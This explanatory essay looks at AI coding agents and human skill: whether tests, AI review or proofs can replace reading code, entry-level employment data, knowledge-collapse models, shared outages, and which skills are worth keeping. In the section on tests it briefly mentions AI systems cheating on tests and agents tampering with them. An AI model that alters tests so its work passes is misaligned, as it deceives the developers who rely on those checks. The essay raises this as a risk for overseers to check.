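Since the survey, some AI companies have moved further away from having people read code. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage where automatic checks guard the code and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

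The staff survey is a useful early record of how heavy users saw the problem, but it can't show whether anyone lost skill, because Anthropic didn't test the respondents. They were volunteers, and their answers weren't anonymous, so they may have given their employer's product too much credit.

### Can automatic checks replace reading?

Some programmers think people can stop reading code if something else checks it. One writer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review argues that programmers "don't need to trust the LLM's output", because they can check it against a specification. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of check.

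| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| AI review | The reviewer found no fault | Faults the AI reviewer can't recognise |
| Machine-checked proof | The program meets a written specification in every case the proof covers | Whether the specification and the proof's assumptions are right |

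Tests are easy to repeat and catch many mistakes that a tired reader would miss. Their main weakness here is that an agent may base both the program and its tests on the same misunderstanding. Someone at the shop could avoid this by writing down one expected result in advance, such as a £45 refund for returning all three shirts. That person would need to remember the vouchers but wouldn't need to know how to read code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite research on AI systems that cheated on tests, so a developer may need to check that the agent hasn't tampered with the tests.

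AI reviewers can read every line of every change, which people can't do at this volume. Michels and colleagues report that Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, says AI used by skilled people has found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found. But Stenberg also had to end curl's rewards for bug reports because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. Skilled people can evidently get a lot from AI review, but this doesn't show that AI review makes their skill unnecessary.

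Adding a second AI reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% when they miss exactly the same faults, and running more copies won't lower that figure. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI models may favour code that resembles their own, and proposes planting known faults to see whether reviewers based on different models catch more of them. Until researchers run this test, a team can't assume that a second AI approval makes missed faults much less likely.

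Extensive AI review can also be expensive. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred agents to review every pull request, bug report and saved change in a project, and received a $1.3 million bill for 30 days.

A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee. A programmer states a property in precise mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms every step of an argument that the program always has that property. For the shop, a useful property would be:

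total refunded on an order ≤ total paid for it

The faulty program breaks this rule when the customer returns the third shirt, because £60 is more than £45. There can therefore be no valid proof that it obeys the rule, and a failed attempt to find one could expose the mistake that tests with one or two shirts had missed. However, a program that never refunds anybody also obeys the rule. The shop could also require the refund for each returned item to equal what the customer paid for it. That rules out a program that never gives refunds, but someone first has to decide that the shop wants this, and how to divide a voucher between three shirts.

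A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. If it assumes that the payment company sends each message only once, the shop can pay a customer twice even though the proof is valid. Someone who knows how payment companies behave has to notice that the assumption is false.

Proofs could still greatly reduce how much code people have to read. The refund rule is one line long, while a program that satisfies it might have hundreds of lines. Proofs work best for requirements that people can state briefly and exactly. They won't help much with a requirement such as making the returns page easy for customers to use.

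People also don't always know what they want until they see the result. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the gaps "only become visible" at the review stage. People can sometimes check the result without reading code. For example, a shop manager who tests a refund page by returning three shirts will see if the refund is too large. But the manager could test the page all afternoon without triggering a bug that pays the refund twice when a message is repeated.

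## How could individual reliance harm a whole economy?

Programmers mostly learn facts like the payment company's repeated messages in their first jobs, while doing simple work that an AI agent can now do more cheaply. A company may save money by giving that work to an agent, and a programmer may save time by asking an agent instead of colleagues. But other companies will later have fewer experienced programmers to hire, and other programmers will find fewer posted answers to their questions. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Because of them, choices that suit each person and firm can still leave everyone worse off.

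### Why employers may hire too few juniors

Junior employees' routine work covers part of the cost of training them. Suppose a junior programmer costs an employer £80,000 for a year, including the time a senior colleague spends helping them. The junior fixes simple bugs and writes tests, work worth £60,000, and learns skills worth £80,000 over the rest of their career. The employer gets only £30,000 of the value of those skills, because trained programmers can leave or ask for more pay. The other £50,000 goes to the programmer, later employers and their customers. Now suppose AI can do much of the routine work, so the junior's work is worth only £40,000.

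| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 60 | 40 |
| Training value the employer captures | 30 | 30 |
| Cost | −80 | −80 |
| **Employer's gain from hiring** | **10** | **−10** |
| Training value that goes to others | 50 | 50 |
| **Society's gain from hiring** | **60** | **40** |

The employer now loses 10 by hiring, so it doesn't hire, although society would still gain 40. (This treats the cost of 80 as the value of what the junior and the senior colleague could have produced elsewhere.)

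A junior could fix this by accepting lower pay. If the junior took 15 less, the employer would gain 5, and the junior would give up 15 now for skills that may be worth much more later. But a junior with rent to pay may not be able to afford the cut, and the law or company policy may set a minimum salary.

The result also depends on how long people will need the skills. If AI will soon do senior programmers' work too, a year's training might be worth only 30 in total. Society would then lose 10 by hiring the junior (40 + 30 − 80), and employers would be right to stop hiring juniors. How serious the lack of juniors is therefore depends partly on how good AI will be in ten years.

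AI could also make juniors more attractive to employers even as those juniors learn less. Suppose a junior with an agent produces 90, but delegates so much that the year's training is worth only 20, of which the employer captures 7.5. The employer gains 17.5, more than before AI, but society's gain falls from 60 to 30, a loss that wouldn't show up in a count of junior jobs.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Ide that formalizes the training problem. In that model, firms that automate entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices have fewer chances to pick up unwritten know-how by working alongside experts.

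### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The study ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

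The gap has widened since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, when the same measure gave 15%. The main figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and 16%, aren't comparable with the 19% because the researchers had adjusted them for changes in each firm's overall employment. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reported that with this adjustment the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, which suggests that something other than AI caused at least part of the earlier fall. The adjusted estimates have since become less reliable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) says that after improvements to the data, they depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

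Interest rates are one rival explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work is another, since it may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both, along with education, by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

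| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

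Education matters more, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no more than 35% of workers have degrees in any of the least exposed occupations.

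The pandemic also makes the cause of the decline harder to identify. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations boomed until mid-2020, then fell relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling. A return to pre-pandemic levels therefore can't explain the later decline, but a trend that began before ChatGPT might have continued without it.

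The size of the gap is also in doubt. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points and could have been zero, while the comparable figure in the ADP data was 13 points. ADP's sample contains too many large firms, and the main analysis leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

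It is even harder to say how much AI has reduced the employment of young software developers. A slump in technology could explain much of the fall among them. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. The slump can't explain the whole pattern, because the overall gap barely changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the fall among young developers "precipitous" and say it has several causes.

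Some of the results fit the training problem well. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than from people losing or leaving their jobs, as we would expect if employers had stopped investing in beginners. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Young people's starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, so they don't seem to be accepting lower salaries in return for training, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

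But these figures can't show that employers are training too few people, because employment would fall in the same way if the economy needed fewer developers. The clearest sign of underinvestment would be a later shortage of experienced workers, with employers bidding up their pay, which could take ten years to appear. Suppose young developers' employment stayed 19% below normal for ten years, and none of the missing people entered the profession later. With careers of 40 years, the profession would be only about 5% smaller (0.19 × 10 ÷ 40), but it would have 19% fewer people in their early thirties, when many would start to supervise others.

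Falling enrolment in computer science could give an earlier warning, because students choose a subject years before they apply for jobs. But students may avoid the subject because they expect AI to do the work, or because they have heard that developers can't find jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. A fall might also be harmless if enrolment had grown beyond what employers needed.

### Young mathematicians

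Many early-career mathematicians are already reconsidering their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 85% were graduate students, and the rest held temporary research posts. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic job.

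Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may have changed since. The survey spread through department email lists and conference group chats, and people who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues call it "an informal temperature check". The 69.9% would include someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% as well as someone who had decided to leave.

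Some of the written answers describe the training problem. One respondent wrote their first paper because an older student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do those calculations easily, but the project gave the respondent a mentor for the rest of their doctorate. "Small projects matter for students to learn things", they wrote, and they suggested giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could do them. Another respondent feared that a university choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a young researcher would choose the AI. A third thought it equally plausible that mathematics would need more people to keep up with what AI produces.

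Mathematics is a more extreme case than programming, because AI has taken on the hardest research as well as beginners' calculations. If mathematicians' main job becomes understanding and explaining AI's proofs, the field will still need people with deep training, but some who entered it to solve problems may not want that job.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

An economy could lose knowledge if fewer people are trained. Acemoglu and colleagues describe another way, in which each person stops contributing to what everyone knows. Acemoglu won a Nobel prize in economics, and the model quickly became famous. Its result depends on several conditions, but people often described it as showing that AI was certain to destroy human knowledge.

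Suppose a programmer's system crashes because of a rare bug. To fix it, the programmer needs general knowledge, such as how databases behave, and knowledge of their own case, such as how this system uses its database. Working on the bug teaches them about both. They benefit from having a working system, but if they post an explanation online, nearly all of the explanation's benefit goes to strangers.

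The model measures each kind of knowledge by its precision, which is higher when people's estimates tend to be closer to the truth. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares, and *Y* the precision of someone's knowledge of their own case:

*Y* = what they already know + *a* × effort + accuracy of the AI's advice

Here *a* is how much they learn from each unit of effort. People succeed at each part of the task if their estimate is close enough to the truth. The chance of this, *G*, is 68% when precision is 1, 95% when it is 4 and 99.7% when it is 9. Each person chooses how much effort to make, to maximise:

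payoff = *g* × *G*(*X*) + *c* × *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of effort

In this equation, *g* is the value of general knowledge on its own, and *c* is the extra value of getting both parts right. Knowledge of one's own case has no value by itself. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom but knows nothing about the disease can't treat the patient.

Accurate AI advice makes effort less worthwhile. Suppose a programmer starts with a precision of 1 and could add 3 by working hard. Without AI, that work raises the chance of understanding their own case from 68% to 95%. If AI advice has already added 3, the same work raises the chance only from 95% to 99%. A sensible programmer will work less and will be better off in the short run.

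General knowledge has the opposite effect. Members of a community gain more from studying their own problems when the community knows more. The 27-point gain helps only if the programmer also gets the general part right, so it counts for about 26 points when *G*(*X*) is 95% and only about 10 when it is 38%.

The last equation describes how shared knowledge changes:

next period's *X* = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (*X* + new contributions) + rate of change]

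New contributions depend on everyone's effort and on how well the community pools what people learn. Knowledge also goes out of date, as when a new version of a database makes old answers wrong. For example, suppose the precision of shared knowledge, *X*, is 5 and the rate of change is 0.1. If people contribute 5, precision rises to 10, and then changes in the world bring it back down to 5 (1 ÷ (1/10 + 0.1)), so shared knowledge is stable. If AI halves contributions to 2.5, precision falls to about 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle near 3.9 if contributions stayed at 2.5. But effort is less worthwhile when people know less in common, so contributions shrink again.

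Whether this spiral stops depends mainly on how strongly people respond to incentives. The model represents this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | What happens to shared knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles at a positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate |
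| Above 4 | Below a tipping point | Stays high if it starts high enough, otherwise collapses to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the tipping point | Collapses to zero wherever it starts |

The threshold of 4 comes from the case where very little shared knowledge is left. If that knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to half, so they do more than enough and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

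In the model, people's welfare first rises as AI becomes more accurate, because they get better advice, and then falls once the loss of shared knowledge outweighs that benefit. This implies an ideal level of accuracy. If AI is more accurate than that, the best policy in the model is to make its advice deliberately less accurate, after a temporary ban if shared knowledge has already fallen too far. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, but the tipping point rises only with the logarithm of a community's ability to pool knowledge. Each further rise in the accuracy people can safely use therefore requires a much larger improvement in pooling than the last.

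### How realistic is the collapse?

An elasticity of 4 is high. At that level, a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this elasticity for learning. They expect it to vary between fields and to be lower where professional standards or curiosity keep people learning. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good their AI is.

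Kallel and El Louadi conclude that collapse is not a meaningful risk when effort responds weakly. In the original model, this is true of sudden collapse but not of slower erosion. Even with an elasticity below 4, shared knowledge approaches zero as the AI's advice approaches perfection. A weaker response may therefore only delay the problem if AI keeps improving and the model's other assumptions hold.

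The model's most important assumption may be that only people produce general knowledge. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some knowledge of its own. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. AI is now doing this on a large scale in mathematics, so the basic model fits that field badly, at least as a prediction of how many theorems there will be, which is a separate question from whether people will understand them.

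Programming falls somewhere in between. An agent can find out how a new database behaves by running it, and could publish what it learns. But if it fixes a bug in a private session and nobody records the cause, what it learned doesn't become shared knowledge, and neither does what the person learned. The next programmer's agent then has to work out the cause again.

There is some evidence that programmers share less than they did. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. They note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. People may also have used the time they saved to work on harder problems, and shared what they learned from them. Many of the lost questions could have been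 repeats of old ones, in which case the site would have lost little knowledge.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) treats this decline, and a similar one on Wikipedia, as suggestive evidence. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure whether programmers find new problems harder to solve because fewer people have written about them, which post counts can't show.

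In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for assuming that everyone is identical and lives for one period, with no older people working alongside younger ones. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about stability, because experienced people who enjoy teaching could preserve knowledge even when doing so brings them no immediate reward. This is a fair criticism, but the training problem could weaken that protection, since experts can't pass much on if nobody hires juniors.

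The model is a weak forecast because its result depends on a number nobody knows and on limits to AI that are already weakening in some fields. It is more convincing as an explanation of why nobody would notice the harm in time. Each person in the model makes a sensible choice and gets better results at first, so a study of individual productivity would find only benefits.

### When everyone gets the same advice

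An economy could also lose variety while keeping all its knowledge. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. In another experiment, rewarding writers for originality led them to copy fewer of the AI's suggestions and produce more varied texts, though these were still less varied than texts written without AI.

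Relying on the same AI matters most where only one attempt needs to succeed. Suppose ten teams are looking for a treatment, each with its own approach and a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Now suppose they all follow the same AI's recommendation, an approach with a 40% chance. Each team has doubled its chance, but because they will all succeed or fail together, the chance that anyone finds a treatment falls to 40%. In practice the teams would still differ somewhat, and a good AI could suggest a different approach to each.

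Another theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion about AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed those beliefs back to them. When one global system replaces several specialised local ones, people learn less accurately about at least one subject. Local systems trained on nearby or topic-specific data improve learning in every case the paper covers. This supports variety among AI systems as well as among people, though it too is a mathematical result that nobody has yet tested on real users.

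### When AI fails for everyone at once

Companies that rely on the same few AI providers also share those providers' failures. Suppose 100 companies each lose their AI on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, an average of one company is affected each day, and it can hire outside help or send customers elsewhere. If all 100 use the same provider, they all lose their AI at once on three or four days a year. Each company loses its AI just as often as before, but the companies that could have helped it or served its customers have lost theirs too.

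One such failure happened in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Keeping accounts with two AI companies may therefore not help if both depend on the same supplier.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, studied what workers do in this situation by asking ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. They were mostly students, along with a junior developer, an English teacher, a DJ and an online content creator. They wrote diary entries whenever they wanted to use AI and gave interviews afterwards.

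Many participants coped by lowering their standards or by waiting. One stopped polishing emails to a professor, and others put tasks off until the study was over. They were reluctant to ask colleagues for help, and one feared being called a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Some of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

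The junior developer described themselves as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant said they would not have joined the study if they'd had a coding assignment that week. All ten participants said AI had hindered their learning, but Oh and colleagues chose them partly for their dependence on it and did not test their skills.

The study probably understates how hard a real outage would be. The participants knew when they would get AI back, and everyone around them still had it. Postponing work for four days usually does little harm, but a hospital or a payment system can't postpone its work, and even an office can't do so for a month. If everybody lost AI at once, the few people who could work well without it would also have far more colleagues asking them for help.

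Governments can cause longer interruptions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. One decision had made both models unavailable for 19 days. Users could do nothing to restore access sooner, and waiting was much less practical for them than it had been for the diary writers.

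Most programmers could have switched to another model. The order covered only two models, and Michels and colleagues count at least ten companies offering leading coding models. Nearly all serious coding tools work with several companies' models, although Anthropic's Claude Code works only with Anthropic's. Michels and colleagues also found that no model had stayed the usual choice for more than about six months since mid-2024, so programmers are used to switching.

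Switching to another AI provider is a good defence when one provider fails and the others have room for its customers. It works less well if millions of people switch at once, or if an order or a fault affects several providers. A business could then fall back on employees who can do the work themselves, but it has to pay for their practice even in years when nothing goes wrong. Other businesses would get some of the benefit, because they could borrow or hire those employees in an emergency, so each business has a reason to keep too few of them.

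## Which skills are worth keeping?

Paying people to practise a skill makes sense only if the skill is worth keeping, and many aren't. Early programmers wrote the instructions that a processor carries out. Programs called compilers now generate those instructions from more readable code. Most programmers today couldn't write the instructions by hand, yet they produce far more useful software than their predecessors did. Practice also takes time that people could spend learning something new. So people aren't necessarily worse off when AI makes a skill fade.

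### Calculators and older adults

People once had the same worry about calculators. Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) pooled 529 results from 79 reports on schoolchildren. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons generally became better at arithmetic and problem solving with pencil and paper. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten in America), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 54 studies that also found gains.

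An older review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, was less favourable. The benefits for calculation were clearest when pupils could also use calculators in the test, but such tests measure assisted performance. The review found little sign that pupils understood mathematics better.

The pupils in Hembree's analysis were still learning arithmetic in the traditional way, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen to children who never learned it. The Education Endowment Foundation's later *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* reflects this, recommending that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils have more frequent access. According to a passage from the same review quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, pupils who use calculators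 while learning mental arithmetic tend to end up using them less, and better. Cavanagh's *The Calculator Question* (2008) describes a Vanderbilt University study in which calculators either helped pupils or made no difference, depending on how well they already knew their multiplication facts.

The closest equivalent in programming would be a student who learns to write and debug small programs by hand and also uses an agent. The calculator studies give some reason to expect that student to do well, but little reason to expect the same of a student who starts with the agent and never learns to write or debug programs by hand.

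The study of over 400,000 older adults mentioned earlier, by Benge and Scullin (2025), is also encouraging. Margondai and colleagues report that its results favour the idea that using technology helps protect the mind ("technological reserve") over the idea that it causes decline ("digital dementia"). But these people had probably learned to write, calculate and find their way long before they owned a smartphone, so the study is better evidence about deskilling than about never-skilling. Technology may also have helped some of them cope without improving their memory. For example, someone who never misses an appointment because their phone reminds them could still forget appointments without the phone.

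### Otto's notebook

On one philosophical view, people may not lose anything when a tool takes over. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while someone with a good memory recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for the other person, so it should count as part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a programmer who always has an AI at hand may not have lost the ability to debug, since the two can still do it together.

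The argument depends on conditions that AI often fails to meet. Otto always has easy access to his notebook and automatically trusts what he reads in it, whereas a programmer has good reason to check what a language model writes. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not making it part of their mind in Clark and Chalmers' sense. Clark and Chalmers also mention a possible further condition, which is that Otto had accepted each fact when he wrote it down, but a programmer has usually never seen the AI's answer before.

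Some philosophers would relax these conditions. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, whom Margondai and colleagues cite, use the term "AI extenders" for systems that extend a person's thinking without needing automatic trust. But they warn that the person's own ability may atrophy and that someone could manipulate the person through the AI. Riva and colleagues describe a framework that instead requires calibrated trust, which means trusting an AI about as much as it deserves. That seems a better standard, but judging how much trust an AI deserves on a particular task takes some skill.

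AI may also become reliable enough to meet the original conditions for some tasks, as compilers arguably have. Even then, the argument wouldn't show that people can safely lose the skill. Otto would be in serious trouble if he lost his notebook, and the loss would be worse if the notebook counted as part of his mind.

AI can also take over more of the thinking than older tools did. To work out the price of three £12 tickets with a 10% discount on a calculator, a pupil first has to decide to multiply 12 by 3 and take off a tenth. A chatbot can take the whole question, choose the method and explain the answer. If people learn mainly by choosing the method, the effects of calculators on learning are a poor guide to the effects of AI.

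### When a skill is still useful

People have four main reasons to keep a skill that an AI also has. They may need it when the AI is unavailable, to catch the AI's mistakes, or to learn something harder, and they may value the understanding for itself.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of how one skill leads to another. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous problem that was then unsolved. Part of the attempt involved looking at the gaps between cubes:

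| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Gaps between those | 6, 6 |

Gowers noticed that the same thing happens with other powers. Fourth powers end in a row of 24s, because 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, just as 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Gowers tried to prove the pattern and failed, but having played with it first made the topic much easier to understand when teachers later covered it. As Gowers points out, this is one person's memory from half a century ago, but it fits the experiments in which people learned from unsuccessful attempts. An 11-year-old who asked a chatbot for the proof would have had the right answer but might never have looked at the gaps.

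This reason applies mostly to learners. A working engineer who has forgotten long division can probably still do algebra, even if learning long division once helped. The reason also depends on people still needing the harder skill. If AI takes over that skill too, the steps leading up to it lose much of their practical value.

### Understanding for its own sake

If an AI were always available, never made mistakes and could do every harder task too, the only reason to keep a skill would be that people value the understanding. In mathematics, whether to keep a skill for that reason alone is no longer a purely hypothetical question.

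On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which others spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work. They also point out that years of training teach people to ask new questions as well as to produce answers, so an AI that supplies only answers replaces only part of what the training provides.

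The idea is older than AI. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, had already chosen to think about mathematical ideas without AI, according to a statement in *End of Civilization News*.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but several mathematicians objected to it. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of it but declined to sign. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks both attitudes are acceptable and didn't want to tell the second group that they were wrong.

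Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nguyen argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge, now that GPS does it. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans makes a similar comparison with browsing library shelves, a treasured way of discovering things that has largely disappeared.

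The comparison with longitude works better for calculation than for understanding. Sailors wanted to know their position, and GPS provides it. But a computer's confirmation that a theorem is true doesn't explain why it is true. An AI could explain the proof, and people could then understand it without having the skill to find it. That might satisfy many people, though Gowers's story suggests that they would understand the proof less well.

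M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose response appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they overlooked their own profession's part in the problem. He argues that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing results. As a remedy, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that new explanations showing why an idea is natural should earn academic credit, as proofs have. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also thinks human understanding can deepen while the production of mathematics depends on it less, but warns that understanding could stall if universities don't adapt.

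None of these critics denies that understanding is valuable, but they disagree about whether it comes first and who should protect it. A university or a hobbyist may have good reason to pursue understanding that has no practical use. A software company usually doesn't, so an employer has to rely on the practical reasons for valuing understanding.

### What is practice worth?

An employer can estimate whether practice pays. Suppose a company has 50 engineers, each costing $100 an hour, and asks them to spend 40 hours a year working without AI. The cost is $200,000 (50 × 40 × $100). Suppose that in a serious failure that the AI couldn't fix, engineers who had kept their skills would save the company $5 million. Practice pays on average when:

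yearly chance of failure × $5 million > $200,000

The break-even chance is 4% ($200,000 ÷ $5 million). If better AI makes such failures rarer, practice stops paying.

| Yearly chance of failure | Average saving per year | Gain or loss after paying for practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | +$300,000 |
| 4% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 2% | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | −$150,000 |

But a more reliable AI may lead the company to depend on it more. If the chance of failure falls to 1% but skilled engineers would now save $20 million in a failure, keeping them in practice breaks even again. A more capable model can still become unavailable because of a network fault or a government order.

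The company could have only some of its engineers practise. Suppose ten well-practised engineers could save $4 million of the $5 million. Their practice costs $40,000, so it pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 1%. Having the other 40 engineers practise costs another $160,000 and saves only $1 million more, so it pays for itself only if the chance is above 16%. As AI becomes more reliable, it may therefore make sense for fewer engineers to practise, and for the company to make sure that those who do don't all leave at once.

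Companies will find it hard to know which row of the table applies to them. At a 4% yearly chance of failure, about two-thirds of companies would have no failure in ten years (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and some would conclude that the practice had been a waste. A company also has too little reason to pay for practice if others share the damage. If a failure would also cost its customers $5 million, and skilled engineers could prevent that loss, practice is worthwhile for society when the yearly chance of failure is above 2%, but the company breaks even only at 4%.

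The calculation so far leaves out everyday mistakes. Practice costs $4,000 per engineer per year. Suppose each engineer approves 200 of the AI's changes a year, 5% contain a serious mistake, and practice helps the engineer catch an extra tenth of those mistakes. The engineer then catches one more mistake per year, so practice pays for itself if a missed mistake costs more than $4,000, even if there is never a disaster. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, practice pays for itself only if a missed mistake costs more than $20,000.

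All these figures are invented, and the least certain may be the 40 hours a year assumed to be enough to keep the skill. The pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better when they faced a new fault.

### Which programming skills?

Syntax recall, or remembering exactly how to write something in a programming language, is probably the easiest programming skill to give up. Someone without AI can look up a forgotten command in seconds, and the computer rejects many syntax mistakes. But people who check code still need to be able to read it. In Python, for example, if a is a list, "b = a" gives it a second name instead of copying it, so a later change to b also changes a. The program may run without an error message, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule will miss the bug. Beginners therefore need to learn what code means, even if they later forget some of the exact syntax.

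The case for keeping debugging skills is stronger. Someone who can trace a fault is useful when the AI is unavailable, and can also test whether the AI has found the cause of a problem or only hidden the problem. Debugging also teaches people how systems behave, which they need to know to design one, so beginners have a reason to debug by hand even if they will rarely have to later. The case is narrower for experienced staff, because agents are already good at finding faults and a company may need only a few people who can take over from them.

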